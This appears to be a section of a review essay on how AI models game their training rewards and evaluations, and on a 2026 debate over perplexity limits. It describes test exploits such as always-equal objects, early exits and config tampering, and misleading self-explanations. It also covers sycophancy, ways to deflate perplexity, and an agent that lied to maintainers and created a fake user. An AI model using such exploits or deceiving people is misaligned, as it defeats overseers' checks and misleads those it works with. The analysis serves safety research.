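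Beigi and colleagues studied a model that had learned to look for loopholes in tests. Their tests had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, stop the test process early, or use a configuration file to interfere with the tests. When the researchers blocked some of these, the model switched to the others. Blocking a loophole can therefore lower the rate of one exploit without making the whole test much safer. Thaman also expects diminishing returns, since stronger models may find subtler exploits and need more complicated evaluations.

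The same experiment shows why a model's own explanation is an uncertain basis for judging whether it cheated. On a sorting task, the model began by sorting the list. By step 40 of training, it was returning an object that compared as equal to anything, and its explanation described this as a correct solution. The explanation at step 80 expressed doubt about whether the trick counted, and the one at step 140 acknowledged that the problem was unsolved but predicted that the tests would accept the answer. An evaluator who counted only admitted cheating would have missed the hack at step 40.

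### Ratings, rubrics, tests and proofs

Evidence from practice is strongest for comparing two versions of the same test. It is much weaker for comparing different kinds of objective, because developers use them for different tasks. For example, they use human ratings for essays and advice, and automated checks for code and arithmetic.

*Human ratings* can reflect qualities that nobody knows how to write down, but raters also reward whatever impresses them. Wang and colleagues write that a model can learn to exaggerate flattery, padding, an authoritative tone and attractive formatting. Ulurmak and Kurban found that how often models flatter people varies with the task, the preference data and the training method.

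Thaman found that, at each of the four companies, models trained mainly to reason by reinforcement learning used exploits more often than models whose training put more weight on general helpfulness and safety. The benchmark only detects exploits that involve files, tests and required steps, so a model that agreed with every false statement a user made could still have an exploit rate of zero. The results therefore don't show that models game human ratings less than they game tests.

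*Learned reward models* add their own errors to those of the raters. If the training data comes from an AI judge instead of people, the reward also inherits that judge's blind spots and biases. Most of the evidence that one reward model withstands more optimisation than another comes from the controlled experiments, where larger models and more data helped. Evidence from released models is hard to use for this comparison because outsiders see only the final model, not the alternatives the developer could have trained.

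*Written rubrics* replace a general impression with a list of criteria. This should reduce the influence of length and tone if the judge applies the criteria strictly. But a model can then satisfy the list and neglect everything else. Wang and colleagues associate rubric grading with selective compliance and concealed errors. In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk trained a legal model with a reward that counted citations and legal terms, and the model learned to supply them without giving a verdict. A more detailed rubric would have required a verdict. Whether adding criteria makes a rubric safer depends on what the model can still leave out.

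*Visible tests* give the same result however well the model describes its program, but the model may be able to read or edit the tests. Thaman points out that SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, also keeps its test files where the model can read them, so these opportunities aren't limited to artificial tasks.

*Hidden tests* should be harder to game than visible tests that make the same checks, because a model can't tailor its code to known cases. R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures passed the visible check and failed the hidden one, but o3's copied answers passed the hidden check because they were correct. Hidden tests can detect wrong answers but not whether correct answers were copied, which matters to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without an answer file to copy.

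Hiding a test can also make a model more likely to take a shortcut. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data or conditions hidden from the model. Thaman suggests that a model is more likely to fake a result when it can't check its own work. The evidence is thin, because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1 per cent at five steps represents about five chains out of 65.

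Both kinds of test have further weaknesses as training rewards. Even if the model never sees a hidden test, each reward gives it some information about what the test accepts. Moya and colleagues found that wrong answers accepted by a verifier can become more common during training while the reward rises. Tests also need to be updated as systems become more capable, which will become difficult if Wang and Huang are right that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as the number of tools grows.

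*Formal proof checkers* have the strongest case, in principle, for being hard to game. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so persuasive style and lucky guesses don't help. As long as the checker has no bugs and the model can't alter it or add axioms, this protection doesn't weaken as models become more capable. None of the other objectives has a comparable guarantee. However, Thaman's benchmark has no proof tasks, so it gives no rate of gaming to compare with the rates for tests.

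The remaining way to game a proof checker is through the statement to be proved. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and the proof is valid. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input closes this loophole. But a person still has to notice the omission, and nobody can write the full statement for aims such as giving good advice. A proof checker is therefore much safer than a rating for the questions it can settle, but it can't replace ratings for other questions.

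### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, the question of which measure is harder to game became a policy dispute. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use *perplexity* to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Its *loss*, the natural logarithm of the perplexity, is 2.08 nats. Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

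Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

A model trained on a reward can gain by scoring well without doing the task. A perplexity limit reverses this incentive, because a company gains if its model scores badly without being any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

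A company could also succeed with a less drastic trick, moving half the probability in every prediction to a symbol that never occurs in the text. The model's perplexity would double, and its loss would rise by 0.69 nats. Anyone with access to the model could recover the original predictions by ignoring the symbol and doubling the other probabilities.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless call perplexity "less gameable" than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete metric. Its concreteness is a reason to prefer it only if somebody checks the calculation. They propose that technical auditors read the training algorithms and data, and try to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant tricks, but think it is unclear in harder cases what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have legitimate reasons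 to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text into tokens, and either could affect the measured perplexity.

The temptation to get round a limit would also grow over time. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in full. A company that broke the limit later could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of restrictions.

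On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarises them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

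Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training methods to worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, limiting one imperfect measure could lead companies to optimise harder for the imperfect rewards in those environments.

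The first objection is convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had already named this weakness and proposed using other measurements as well. The two sides differ less on gaming than they appear to. Larsen and colleagues also accept that companies could manipulate perplexity, and want a third party to judge compliance. Kaplan likewise wants auditors inside the laboratories, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

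Kaplan proposed tracking loss alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A capability score taken after all training would detect the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. But a company under a limit would have a reason to score low, so the test would need the same auditing. Using several measures helps if a trick that worsens one leaves the others unchanged, because the disagreement would then alert an auditor.

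### Christiano's warning

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In Field's account, Christiano warned that this training gives models an incentive to get high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

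Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, it lied to them and created a fake user to argue that they should accept the code. Unlike the people in the earlier cases, the maintainers weren't grading the agent, which needed their approval only to complete its task. But the agent still tried to manipulate their judgement, and a model that did the same to its raters would undermine human ratings more than one that only flattered them. The incident shows that a released model can behave this way, but not how often.

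In an interview published the same week, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Christiano also put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These figures are his own judgements. Exploit rates like Thaman's can't confirm or refute them, because those rates describe weaker models on tasks where a successful exploit does little harm.
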